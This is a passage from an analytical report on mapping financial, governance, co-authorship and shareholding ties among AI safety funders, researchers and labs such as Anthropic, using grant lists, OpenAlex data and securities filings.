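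The closure also splits the record of who chose the grants between funders. The old fund's managers resigned together. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, some of them planned to continue part-time at the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and at Lightcone Commons, a new funder that uses SFF's process. The same people may therefore keep choosing grants at funds with different names, while the old database continues under a new team.

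Manifund, a platform where people post projects and donors fund them, is the most open of these funders. It publishes each project's proposer, title, summary, cause tags and amount before anyone has funded it, so the reasoning behind a request is usually public even when a donor's reasons are not. However, Manifund lists unfunded proposals alongside funded ones. For instance, a campaign for an Oregon ballot measure to ban the slaughter and hunting of animals is tagged "Long-Term Future Fund" but shows an amount of $0. A program that treated tags as ties would link the fund to a campaign it may never have supported. Filtering out rows with no money removes most such errors.

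The Future of Life Institute both receives large gifts and makes grants, so a map needs the finances section of its website for ties to its donors and the grantmaking section for ties to the researchers it funds. Elon Musk's $10 million gift in 2015 paid for research grants that the institute awarded. Leaving the institute off the map would link Musk directly to researchers he had not chosen, and counting both the gift and the grants as new money would double the amount.

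Longview Philanthropy, which directed more than $60 million to AI safety in 2025, is much less open. According to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, it sends reports on its private funds to donors rather than the public, which lets those funds support confidential or riskier projects. Giving What We Can reported that Longview is also closing the Emerging Challenges Fund.

Even a complete grant list may have little to do with AI safety. In October 2026, OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) named 163 nonprofits that would share $50 million. They are community service groups, arts organisations and local newsrooms, and they can use any AI product or none. Counting every OpenAI Foundation grantee as part of AI safety would add all 163 to the map.

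### How much the lists cover

Coefficient's public databases list about 226 AI safety grants for 2025, worth about $400 million. SFF is the next largest funder with a detailed public list, at $35 million. Any map based on grant lists will therefore mostly show Coefficient's grants, and gaps in Coefficient's databases will affect it more than gaps in any other funder's list.

Nobody outside Coefficient knows how large those gaps are. It gave roughly $1 billion to all causes in 2025, but most of what it gave beyond the $400 million went to global health, farm animal welfare and other work, so the total gives no useful upper limit on unpublished AI safety grants. The $400 million also isn't what recipients spent in 2025. For example, it includes FAR.AI's $28.7 million grant, about 7% of the $400 million, which covers three years.

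The number of grants can be just as misleading. Manifund made about 234 grants in 2025, slightly more than Coefficient, but they totaled only about $6 million. Coefficient's average grant was almost 70 times as large. A map that draws every grant as a line of the same width will make Manifund look as important as Coefficient.

Adding up the funders' grants also counts some money twice. Coefficient funds BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began making its own grants in 2026. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund, so both can report the same dollar. Lightcone Commons starts with money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund, all of whom already appear elsewhere. A total of new money should count only the first donor's payment, but a map of ties should include every transfer.

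More money would make these ties harder to map. Stan reported that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Only part of that projected money would go to AI safety. But if new donors prefer advisers who keep their reports private, the public lists could grow while covering a smaller share of the field.

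### Conflicts of interest

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* still requires everyone who investigates grants to keep a list of personal relationships that could affect their work, and to update it at least once a year. The list covers family, romantic partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and people who support them financially. The legal team reviews it and recommends a response, such as telling the people who approve the grant, bringing in an independent reviewer, or taking the investigator off the grant.

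Recusal is therefore possible but not automatic, which partly answers the earlier criticism. Coefficient keeps the lists internal, so an outsider who finds that an investigator once worked for a grantee can't tell whether Coefficient treated this as a conflict or how it responded.

The policy also discourages staff from joining the boards of grantees, but allows it under certain conditions. Coefficient employees have sat on the board of Effective Ventures Foundation, for instance. The policy encourages staff to consider acting instead as board observers, who attend meetings but don't vote. That probably reduces conflicts of loyalty, but it also makes the tie harder to find, because grantees don't have to name observers in a Form 990 or in Companies House filings.

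SFF names most of its recommenders. In 2025 they included Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, in a round that recommended $1,607,000 for MIRI. This looks less worrying because Bourgon and Soares were on the Main Track, which recommended only $46,000 of that amount, while the Freedom Track recommended the other $1,561,000. That would fit with the two of them having stayed out of the decision, though SFF's table doesn't give individual recommenders' numbers. Three of the twelve recommenders chose to remain anonymous, so outsiders can't make the same check for them.

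GiveWell has kept a public page of relationships since 2013. GiveWell's *Relationship Disclosures* (2013), which it last updated in May 2025, covers ties between its staff, board members and advisers and the organisations it funds. GiveWell mainly recommends grants for global health, but the page turns out to be one of the better sources on Anthropic:

- Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a member of its board, also sits on GiveWell's board. That is an interlock between GiveWell and Anthropic.
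- Neil Buddy Shah and Kanika Bahl serve on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose some of Anthropic's directors. Shah runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and Bahl runs Evidence Action, and GiveWell has recommended several grants to each organisation.
- Norma Altshuler, a senior program officer at Open Philanthropy, sits on GiveWell's board.

GiveWell adds that the trustees have no role in choosing Amodei as a director, and that she takes no part in its board's decisions about Shah, Bahl or their organisations. The board lists alone show that Amodei helps govern a funder of two people who help govern her company. GiveWell's notes make these ties look much less like a channel for favours, provided GiveWell follows its own rule.

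A disclosure page can show ties that a grant list leaves out. Open Philanthropy's old database lists a $10,443,685 grant to the Clinton Health Access Initiative for an incubator, under charities recommended by GiveWell. GiveWell says on its own page that Shah was its managing director until April 2022, when he left to run the initiative. GiveWell consulted him and his colleagues during the investigation and made the grant that August. It also says he took no part in its discussions with the initiative about later grants of $6.6 million and $15.1 million.

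The page also shows why Open Philanthropy worried about privacy. It records that one employee rented a flat from a board member of Evidence Action, and that another shared a house with Karnofsky. Few people reading about malaria grants need these details, and someone might turn down a job to avoid being listed.

Coefficient could state in each database entry whether the investigator had a close tie to the recipient, what kind of tie it was, and whether someone else reviewed the grant, while keeping names and living arrangements private. The legal team already has all of this information, so publishing it would take little work, and readers could at least see how often conflicts come up and what Coefficient does about them.

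## Publication databases: co-authorship, affiliation and acknowledged funding

Research papers record ties that tax returns and grant lists rarely show. An author list shows who worked together, affiliations show where each author worked at the time, and acknowledgements often name a funder. Staff at a lab may publish with staff at a nonprofit that evaluates its models even if no money passes between the two organisations, and the paper may be the only public record of their contact.

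### What OpenAlex stores

The usual free source for this work is OpenAlex, a nonprofit database that launched in January 2022 as the successor to Microsoft Academic Graph. In its 2026 roadmap, OpenAlex (2026) put its size at 477 million works. Five kinds of record matter for mapping ties:

| Record | Start of its ID | Main outside identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Work (a paper, book or dataset) | W | DOI, a permanent number for a document |
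| Author | A | ORCID, a number that researchers register for themselves |
| Institution | I | ROR, an open registry of research organisations |
| Funder | F | ROR and Crossref's funder registry |
| Award (a single grant) | G | The funder's own grant number |

OpenAlex assigns a single ID to records it judges to describe the same person or organisation. Its *Data reference* warns that these judgements can be wrong, and that OpenAlex merges records when it finds duplicates. According to OpenAlex's *Disambiguation*, a model compares names, co-authors, institutions, topics, citations and any ORCID to determine whether two names belong to one person. Because co-authorship helps determine the IDs, a co-authorship map built on them is partly circular. OpenAlex also replaced every author ID in July 2023, so IDs copied from an older study won't match current records.

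OpenAlex has no direct evidence of payments. OpenAlex's *Funders* explains that the database takes funders' names from papers' metadata and funders' own grant records, and matches them to a list of about 45,000 organisations. *Awards* counts about 17 million grants. Some have an amount, dates and a lead investigator, while others have little more than a grant number. Most of the funders that OpenAlex names as sources are government agencies or large research foundations. Coefficient Giving isn't named, though the published list is incomplete.

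The database has changed a lot since late 2025:

- In November 2025 OpenAlex finished rebuilding its system, a project called Walden, and added more than 190 million works, mostly datasets and repository records. Their quality is lower on average, so OpenAlex's *key concepts* notes that searches leave them out by default.
- Around the start of 2026 it made awards a separate kind of record and began searching the full text of papers for funders' names.
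- In early 2026 it split about 3.2 million author profiles that had combined different people, and restored institution IDs for about 20 million works, according to OpenAlex's *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026).
- A search by institution used to miss papers if the affiliated author came after the first 100 names. Lovakov and Sterligov (2026), in *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications*, confirm that OpenAlex has fixed this, which matters for lab reports with very long author lists.

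These changes can look like changes in the world. Haupka (2026), in *Walden*, found that the share of journal articles from 2018 to 2024 with at least one funder listed rose from 19.5% in a September 2025 copy of the database to 25% in a February 2026 copy. Anyone using OpenAlex should therefore record the date of their copy.

Semantic Scholar, a free service from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, is good for finding computer science papers, abstracts and citations, but it lacks funder records like those in OpenAlex. Dimensions, a commercial database, links papers to grants, patents and policy documents. It restricts some access and doesn't fully publish its matching methods, so its results may be harder for outsiders to check.

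### From author lists to a network

The basic way to map co-authorship is to choose a set of papers, give each author one ID, and draw a tie between every two people who appear on the same paper. If each tie counts equally, the few papers with very long author lists dominate the map.

In *Who is the best connected scientist?*, the physicist Mark Newman proposed a correction that gives each pair of co-authors on a paper with *n* authors a weight of 1/(*n* − 1). This assumes that each author divides their time equally among the *n* − 1 others. If two people have written several papers together, the weight of their tie is the sum of the weights from those papers. In Newman's example, two scientists share papers with four, two and three authors, so their tie has a weight of 1/3 + 1 + 1/2, or 11/6.

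Here is the calculation for a three-author paper and a twenty-author lab report:

| | Three authors | Twenty authors |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 3 | 190 |
| Newman's weight for each pair | 1/2 | 1/19, or about 0.053 |
| One author's total, unweighted | 2 | 19 |
| One author's total, weighted | 1 | 1 |
| Whole paper, unweighted | 3 | 190 |
| Whole paper, weighted | 1.5 | 10 |

Without weights, the lab report adds 63 times as many ties as the small paper. Someone whose only co-authored paper is the report has 19 ties, while someone who wrote six papers with the same two colleagues has two. With Newman's weights, their totals are 1 and 6, the number of papers each wrote with others.

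Newman found this distortion in physics. In a database of high-energy physics, where experimental papers can have hundreds of authors, scientists had an average of 173 collaborators over five years. In a collection limited to high-energy theory, the average was about four. When he ranked physicists by their average distance from everyone else, experimentalists always ranked highest. After he weighted the ties, one theorist with three collaborators ranked fifth among about eight thousand physicists, because those ties were strong and the three collaborators were well connected.

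Even after weighting, the lab report has almost seven times the total weight of the three-author paper. That is reasonable for a map of people, but less so for a map of organisations. If 18 of the report's authors work at the lab and two at a nonprofit, they form 36 pairs across the two organisations for what may have been one small project. It is probably better to count each paper once for each pair of organisations.

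Newman's rule also gives only a rough estimate of who worked closely together. Two people who led a twenty-author project may have spoken every day, while other coauthors may never have met.

### Safety and ethics researchers

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used co-authorship to measure how separate AI safety is from AI ethics, a neighbouring field concerned with bias, fairness and accountability. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then filtered them by keyword and with a language model to get 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Their co-authorship network includes only the 4,564 authors who wrote at least two of these papers.

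The paper's main result is that 83.1% of ties join two people from the same field. These people can't all work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, as the paper describes them. By its definition, a purely safety author has no papers that match an ethics keyword and so could never share a paper with a purely ethics author. Among exclusive authors, the figure would therefore have to be 100%. The paper also classes 51% of the authors in the network as mixed.

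They also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' ties stay within safety and 68.2% of ethics researchers' ties stay within ethics. For each tie between the fields, that implies 2.77 ties within safety and 2.14 within ethics. Dividing 2.77 + 2.14 by 2.77 + 2.14 + 1 gives 83.1%, as it should if the network has only two groups. So they probably assigned each mixed author to whichever field matched more of that author's keywords.

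If so, the result is weaker than it sounds, because about half of the people in the two groups have published work that touches both fields. The labels also depend partly on the ties, since writing a safety paper together pushes both people towards the safety label. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels at random. Shuffling removes this effect from the comparison, so the test can't show how much of the 83.1% comes from it. It would be better to label the people in each pair using only the papers they didn't write together.

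The paper's results on distance look more like a mild separation than the "schism" it describes. Within five steps from co-author to co-author, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with 21.5% when labels are random. But the share is even lower for pairs of ethics researchers, at 15.0%. Within seven steps, 33.8% of pairs across the fields are connected, compared with an average of 34.8% within them, and the difference is not statistically significant.

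I would still expect some divide, since the two fields have different conferences and different funders.

### Industry authors and industry money

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) was an influential early attempt to trace industry money in AI research. It compares large technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's earlier funding of research, and uses hand-coded data on academics' funding. Hand-coding can catch grants and jobs that no paper mentions, but it takes too long for tens of thousands of authors.

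Later studies rely on databases. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) covers 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. Its funder names come from the commercial database Scopus, which took most of them from the papers' acknowledgements. The share of papers acknowledging industry funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. From 2018 to 2022, industry funded about 10% of papers, public or nonprofit bodies funded about 51%, and 39% had no recorded funder.

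The 10% is a lower bound on industry's role, and the true share is probably much higher. A paper by a company's own staff may not acknowledge any funding, because the company paid their salaries. Gnewuch and Ruas also cite an earlier finding that 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social effects in top journals had at least one author with financial ties to Big Tech. The two percentages cover different papers, but much of the gap must come from the 59% including any financial tie, not just acknowledged funding.

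The study is less useful for tracing AI safety funders. It would put Open Philanthropy in the same category as government agencies, and it leaves out NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, because the researchers couldn't match it in their copy of Scopus.

*Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (Maganur and Kejriwal, 2026) examines affiliations in about 127,000 AI preprints (papers posted before or without peer review) from 2021 to 2025. It finds significantly less collaboration between universities and companies than random mixing of authors would produce. This is a weak test of separation, because people mostly write with their own colleagues, so almost any two groups of employers would fall short of random mixing. A more informative test would be whether the gap widens as AI research becomes more expensive.

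### Wrong people and missing employers

A database can create a false link between organisations by merging two people into one author profile, or hide a real link by splitting one person into several profiles.

Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, checked samples of 900 scholars from each of several regions:

| Problem in OpenAlex | Chinese scholars | American scholars |
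|---|---|---|
| More than one author ID | 87 (9.7%) | 54 (6.0%) |
| No author ID found | 72 (8.0%) | 108 (12.0%) |
| At least one title returned more than once | 176 (19.6%) | 391 (43.4%) |

Duplicate titles can double the weight of a tie, because a preprint and its conference version may look like two joint papers. These figures predate OpenAlex's 2026 repairs, so current error rates may be lower. OpenAlex repaired merged profiles first and planned to rejoin split ones afterwards.

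An ORCID helps identify an author, but OpenAlex estimates that ORCID data are right only about 95% of the time. It lists common mistakes, such as a publisher swapping two co-authors' ORCIDs or attaching one author's ORCID to everyone on the paper. In a small field like AI safety, it is practical to check the most connected people by hand, and records that wrongly merge two people are most likely to show up among them.

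Newman's approach is useful when authors have no reliable IDs. He built each network twice. The first version identified people by surname and first initial, which merges too many different people, and the second used surname and all initials, which splits too many people into separate authors. In a large biomedical database, the first version had 1.09 million authors and the second had 1.52 million. If a finding holds in both versions, naming errors probably didn't cause it.

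Affiliations are harder to measure for AI safety because the best checks cover other kinds of research. Lovakov and Sterligov compared 200 German institutions' papers in leading journals and found that OpenAlex had 6.8% fewer links between institutions and papers than Scopus. The data is likely to be worse for preprints, since arXiv, the main server for AI research, doesn't include a structured list of affiliations on a preprint's standard page. Maganur and Kejriwal had to take affiliations from OpenAlex or from web versions of the papers. They then used language models to classify institutions as universities or companies, and the models they tried were right for 86% to 91% of a sample of 100.

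Borrego and Urbano (2025) report in *OpenAlex* that, in an earlier check, more than 60% of the database's records lacked some or all institutional information. OpenAlex has since filled some of these gaps. It also listed eight incorrect past institutions for Borrego and eleven for Urbano.

In one reported case, OpenAlex combined an author's real affiliation with institutions named in the paper's funding section. Anyone counting affiliations could then mistake a funder for an employer. Any tie that matters is worth checking against the paper itself.

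Taking affiliations directly from PDFs avoids some of these gaps but creates others. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) used this method for two large AI conferences, and its software couldn't match 3,173 affiliation strings to a standard name. Small safety nonprofits may also be hard to match because OpenAlex relies on the ROR registry for its institutions, and a new organisation that isn't in ROR may have no institution record.

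### Missing funders

Dalsgaard, Silva and Ai (2026), in *Linking Global Science Funding to Research Publications*, compared databases with the funding sections of actual papers. They checked 250 papers for Web of Science, a commercial database whose funder names they had cleaned up themselves, and 100 each for the other two:

| Database | Real funders it found | Listed funders that were correct | Papers with every funder found |
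|---|---|---|---|
| Web of Science | 73% | 96% | 54% |
| OpenAlex | 64% | 95% | 42% |
| Dimensions | 60% | 86% | 48% |

A funder named in OpenAlex is therefore usually right, but a funder's absence is only weak evidence that it didn't fund the paper. Dalsgaard and colleagues' check used a copy of OpenAlex from September 2025, before most of the full-text searching. Kramer and de Jonge (2026), in *Funding metadata in OpenAlex*, examined 5,004 papers funded by the Dutch Research Council. By February 2026, OpenAlex listed at least one funder for 78% of them, close to the 81% in Dimensions. This test was easier than Dalsgaard and colleagues' because any funder counted, even if the Dutch council was missing.

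AI safety papers may benefit less from the improvement, because many are available only as preprints in a repository. Kramer and de Jonge found that OpenAlex had searched the text of 78% of the articles that were free on publishers' websites, but only 7% of those free only through a repository.

Funders are also hard to match. Authors may thank Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving for what was one funding decision, and OpenAlex doesn't link parent funders to their subsidiaries. Small funders may be missing from OpenAlex's list of funders. A salaried researcher at a nonprofit with a general support grant may have no reason to name the donor in each paper. Funders' grant lists can sometimes fill these gaps, although they don't show which papers a general support grant paid for.

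### Which papers count as AI safety

Every bibliometric study must decide which papers belong to the field, and the choice can determine the result. Roytburg and Miller used 114 safety keywords, including "reward hacking" and "existential risk" but also "testing", "validation" and "honesty". In a trial on hand-labelled papers, the keywords matched 90.7% of safety papers, but the false-positive rate was 41.3%. For ethics, the corresponding rates were 80% and 56%.

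They therefore used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts of the 11,831 papers that had passed the keyword search, which removed almost half of them. The model's decisions matched one human checker's on 91% of a sample of 120 papers and another's on 94%. But they still used keywords to classify each remaining paper as safety, ethics or both. "AI transparency" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, so a simple text search would classify any paper containing "AI transparency" as both.

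Another approach is to select papers by organisation. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) added papers from 35 labs and from selected individuals to an existing collection of safety research. The labs include METR, Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety, Google Research and Meta. This approach finds relevant papers that keyword searches miss, but a network built this way can't show that those labs dominate the field, because the researchers chose them in advance.

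Both methods miss work that isn't in the database. Many safety researchers publish on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI alignment, and Anthropic publishes much of its research on its own websites. Gnewuch and Ruas note that companies such as OpenAI mostly publish through their own channels. Roytburg and Miller also exclude preprints and journals, so their network covers only part of the field's formal research.

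No good estimate seems to exist of how much safety research appears only on forums or lab websites. Publication databases probably underrepresent independent researchers most, including many of those the Long-Term Future Fund supported, because they need conference papers less for their careers. Forum posts can be added by hand, but some authors use pseudonyms, and authors may thank people for comments without listing them as co-authors.

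### What a joint paper shows

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 preprint that helped define the field's technical agenda, has six authors, including Dario Amodei, Christopher Olah and Paul Christiano. Newman's method gives each of the 15 pairs of co-authors a weight of 1/5. The paper is good evidence that these people worked together around 2016. Amodei and Olah co-founded Anthropic about five years later, so a map that used the authors' later employers would show an Anthropic tie that didn't exist when they wrote the paper.

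The paper also links Amodei and Christiano a year before Open Philanthropy disclosed that both were its technical advisers. But the author list doesn't show who paid for their work, whether they advised a funder, or whether either had any control over the other. It also doesn't show that they agreed about anything outside the paper.

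## Share ownership: securities filings, court records and gaps

A donor who owns shares in a lab can gain when that lab prospers, even while paying for research that criticises it. For years, share ownership was the hardest kind of tie to document, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had to publish a list of its owners. Anthropic's Nasdaq listing in November 2026 made public its directors, its largest holders and the people who sold shares in the offering. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, early investors who also fund much of AI safety, are probably in none of these groups.

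### Stakes in private labs

Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, does not publish lists of shareholders. A company there files a certificate of incorporation, which sets out its classes of shares, how many of each it may issue and what rights they carry. Anthropic's certificate was not enough to work out who owned the company. Some shares from its Series C funding round had votes and others did not, and the certificate did not show which investors held which.

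Companies that raise money privately usually file a short notice called Form D with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It lists the sum raised, the number of investors, and the names of directors and executive officers, but not the investors' names.

Commercial sites name investors but not the size of their stakes. *Anthropic Stock*, a page from Nasdaq Private Market, which arranges trades in private shares, includes Sam Bankman-Fried in a long list of investors. His exchange, FTX, bought a large stake, but its bankruptcy estate sold the shares in 2024, so a map built from that list would show a shareholding that no longer exists.

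The FTX bankruptcy produced much better evidence. In early 2024 the estate told the court that it held 7.84% of Anthropic, and its sale papers listed the buyers, share numbers and prices. The first and larger sale raised $884 million, more than half of it from an Abu Dhabi investment company. Court records can be this exact because a judge has to approve the deal, but they cover only the stake in dispute.

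The New York Times reported in March 2025, citing legal filings, that Google owned 14% of Anthropic, could not own more than 15%, and had no voting rights or board seats. The prospectus later gave a very similar figure for Google's stake.

Listed investors must also account for their holdings. Amazon recorded gains of $62.9 billion on its private investments between January and September 2026, mostly from Anthropic, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Readers can't calculate the size of a stake from a gain unless they also know what the investor paid and what price per share it used to value the stake.

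Private foundations report investments on Form 990-PF, with both book and market values. Omidyar Network's Anthropic shares should appear there if its foundation holds them, but they need not appear anywhere if its LLC does. A foundation that invests through a venture fund may list only the fund.

### What Anthropic's filings added

A company that wants to sell shares to the public files a registration form, the S-1, which contains a draft prospectus. It then amends the draft until it sets a price and issues the final version. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, left the price and the number of shares blank but described the share classes in full:

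| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary holders | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mostly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None on general matters | Yes, same as Class A |
| F | An LLC of the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | None |
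| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

A map needs separate lines for money and votes at Anthropic, where financial stakes and voting power are almost unrelated. At most companies, the percentage of shares someone holds gives a fair idea of both.

Control is also divided. According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, the general vote elects three of the seven directors, and the founders' single Class F share decides that vote. The trust elects the other four. It has five trustee positions, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed the final prospectus, and the trustees choose their own successors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, still expects the founders to run the company indefinitely, because they and the employees can together overrule the trust. He thinks the trust would take over only once enough founders had left.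 The two accounts are compatible because Zinner describes who appoints the board, while Mowshowitz considers who would win a serious dispute.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) took these figures, the ones most often quoted for the two companies' stakes, from the amended November filing, which assumed a price of $74 a share, rather than from the October original. The final prospectus, priced at $83 a share, lists 14.6% for Amazon and 13.4% for Google. Neither company had sold shares. Anthropic had enlarged the public offering from 825 million shares to 980 million, which diluted all shareholders, and Google's planned $10 billion purchase bought about 120 million shares at the higher price instead of 135 million.

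Google made that purchase in a $26 billion private sale alongside the offering. The other buyers were Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC Partners, and all seven received Class N shares. Several of them also supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity, so a shareholding and a supply contract can link the same two companies in opposite directions.

Amazon's reported percentage leaves out part of its interest. Amazon holds notes that it can convert into shares only while its stake is at or below 12%, a cap it chose not to waive for the offering. Lichtenberg reports that full conversion would raise its stake to 23.6%. Under SEC rules, a beneficial owner's total includes shares that the owner has a right to acquire within 60 days, so a limit like this one can keep a large claim out of the reported percentage.

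The filings also indicate who sold shares. In the November version, Anthropic was offering 801,351,354 of the 825 million shares, and existing holders were offering the other 23.6 million or so. At $74 each, the holders' shares were worth $1.75 billion, the same amount that *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports the founders were selling. The founders therefore probably supplied all or nearly all of these shares.

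The closing figures are consistent with the founders' sale of 23.6 million shares. Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering came to 1.127 billion shares at $83, including 147 million extra shares that the underwriters bought from the company. That makes $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to Anthropic. The remaining $1.9 billion or so is close to the value of the founders' shares at $83. The founders held about 240 million shares each, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, so together they sold about 1.4% of their stock.

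### Who has to be named

SEC rules require a prospectus to name four kinds of shareholder:

- every director, with the number of shares they own;
- the chief executive, the finance chief and the other best-paid executive officers, also with their holdings;
- anyone the company knows to be the beneficial owner of more than 5% of any class of *voting* shares;
- anyone selling in the offering, with their holdings before and after and any important relationship with the company in the past three years. SEC staff let companies group together small sellers who jointly hold less than 1% of a class.

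The 5% test is far stricter than Britain's 25% threshold for people with significant control, but 5% of Anthropic's Class A shares could be worth as much as $40 billion at the offer price. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares were 14.6% of the total, so Anthropic had about 13.3 billion shares outstanding. Subtracting Amazon's and Google's Class N stock leaves at most 9.6 billion Class A shares, and 5% of that is about 480 million shares. The true threshold is somewhat lower because other partners also hold Class N shares.

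Some of the largest venture investors probably hold less than 5% of Class A stock. Menlo Ventures and Lightspeed Venture Partners each held about $25 billion of stock at the offer price, and Bessemer Venture Partners held about $10 billion, according to *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026). The Menlo and Lightspeed figures come from a CNBC report, and the Bessemer figure comes from a Bessemer partner. A $25 billion stake would reach 5% of Class A only if more than half of Anthropic's stock were nonvoting.

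The word "voting" also matters for Amazon and Google. The 5% rule doesn't reach Class N shares, so Anthropic presumably disclosed these two stakes because its dealings with the companies were too important to leave out. Later filings may be less helpful:

| Filing | Who files | What it adds | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form 3 | Directors, executive officers and holders of more than 10% of a voting class | Their starting position | By the time the shares are registered, or within 10 days for new insiders |
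| Form 4 | The same people | Each purchase, sale or gift | Within two business days |
| Schedule 13D or 13G | Holders of more than 5% of a listed voting class | Size of the stake and, on 13D, its purpose | From five business days to 45 days after the quarter ends |
| Form 13F | Investment managers with at least $100 million in listed shares | Every listed holding | 45 days after the quarter ends |
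| Proxy statement | The company | An updated ownership table | Yearly |

Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic, but no filing requirement in this table covers changes in their unlisted, nonvoting stakes. Their own financial statements will remain the best regular source. Anthropic's founders will be easier to follow, but only those who are directors or executive officers have to file Forms 3 and 4, so a co-founder who leaves management can soon stop reporting, even while holding $20 billion of shares.

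### Moskovitz and Tallinn

When Anthropic announced its first large funding round, for $124 million, in May 2021, it named Tallinn as the lead investor and Moskovitz among the participants. It didn't say how much either man had invested. Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026), a Russian-language summary of a Forbes article, reports that Dario Amodei had approached Tallinn early that year while looking for backers.

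| | Dustin Moskovitz | Jaan Tallinn |
|---|---|---|
| Documented | Early investor; board observer; moved his stake to a nonprofit in early 2025 | Led the first large round in 2021 |
| Estimated | Worth "billions" at the listing | Large enough to have made him a billionaire |
| Unknown | Number of shares; name of the nonprofit | Number of shares; whether he holds them personally |
| Must the prospectus name him? | Almost certainly not | Probably not |

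The best account of Moskovitz's stake is a New York Times article quoted at length in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their shares into a nonprofit so they would not personally profit from selling them on the public market. Their spokesman, Mike Levine, who also spoke for Open Philanthropy in the dispute over Horizon, declined to name the nonprofit.

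Levine's refusal suggests that the prospectus did not list the nonprofit as a holder of more than 5% in the ownership table or as a seller in the selling-stockholder table. The article appeared on November 19, the day after Anthropic set its price, so either listing would already have been public.

The evidence for Tallinn is less direct. He probably held less than 5% of Class A, because a 5% holding would have been worth as much as $40 billion, and Forbes would be unlikely to describe someone with that much as having just become a billionaire. If the founders supplied all the shares sold by existing holders, he wasn't a seller either. He is not a current director. No rule would require Anthropic to disclose whether he, like Moskovitz, had ever attended its board meetings as an observer.

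The prospectus also omits Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI policy grants at Open Philanthropy. He was a full member of Anthropic's board until May 2024, which is a stronger tie than an observer's seat. A prospectus lists only current directors, unlike a Form 990 or the Companies House register. Anthropic's own announcements are the place to find directors who left before it went public.

Two filings could still reveal who holds the Moskovitz shares. The first is Form 13F, which applies to organisations that invest their own money as well as to fund managers. A nonprofit with billions of dollars in listed Class A shares at the end of 2026 would normally have to file one by mid-February 2027. It could ask the SEC to keep a holding confidential, and an outside manager might report the shares instead if the nonprofit has given that manager control of its investments. Tallinn could avoid the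 form by holding his shares in his own name, because it doesn't apply to individuals investing their own money.

The second is the nonprofit's tax return. If the couple gave the shares to a private foundation, the foundation's public Schedule B should name the couple, describe the property and give the date. The Good Ventures Foundation's return for the year to June 2025, which was due in May 2026 with the extension, is the obvious one to check. A public charity or a 501(c)(4) could leave the couple's names out of the public copy.

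### Funders who own part of a lab

Moskovitz told the Times that he and Tuna invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. Tallinn told the BBC in December 2026 that AI training needs to stop, and that he expects human extinction within a few years if people lose control of AI (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*).

Critics worry more about incentives than about such statements. Moskovitz is the largest funder of AI safety nonprofits, and Tallinn is the main donor behind the next largest public grant list. Some of the groups they support test Anthropic's models or lobby for rules that would affect its business. A grantee that knows its donor owns Anthropic shares might go easier on the company without being asked. Anthropic forbids its outside evaluators to hold its equity, but an evaluator's donor may hold shares, and the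 evaluator may not know about them.

Lina Khan made a related argument about the cloud companies. As chair of the Federal Trade Commission, she opened an inquiry into their investments in AI labs, and she told Axios that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had feared. Her case is stronger than the one against the donors, because Amazon and Google are also Anthropic's suppliers, distributors and competitors. But cloud companies mostly lack the donors' influence over who can afford to criticise the labs.

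Giving the shares to a nonprofit removes only part of the conflict of interest. Moskovitz no longer gains personally, but the nonprofit can give away more money if Anthropic's share price rises, so any group hoping for that money also has an interest in a higher price. Selling the shares and buying something else would do more to remove the conflict. Nobody outside the nonprofit knows whether it has sold any.

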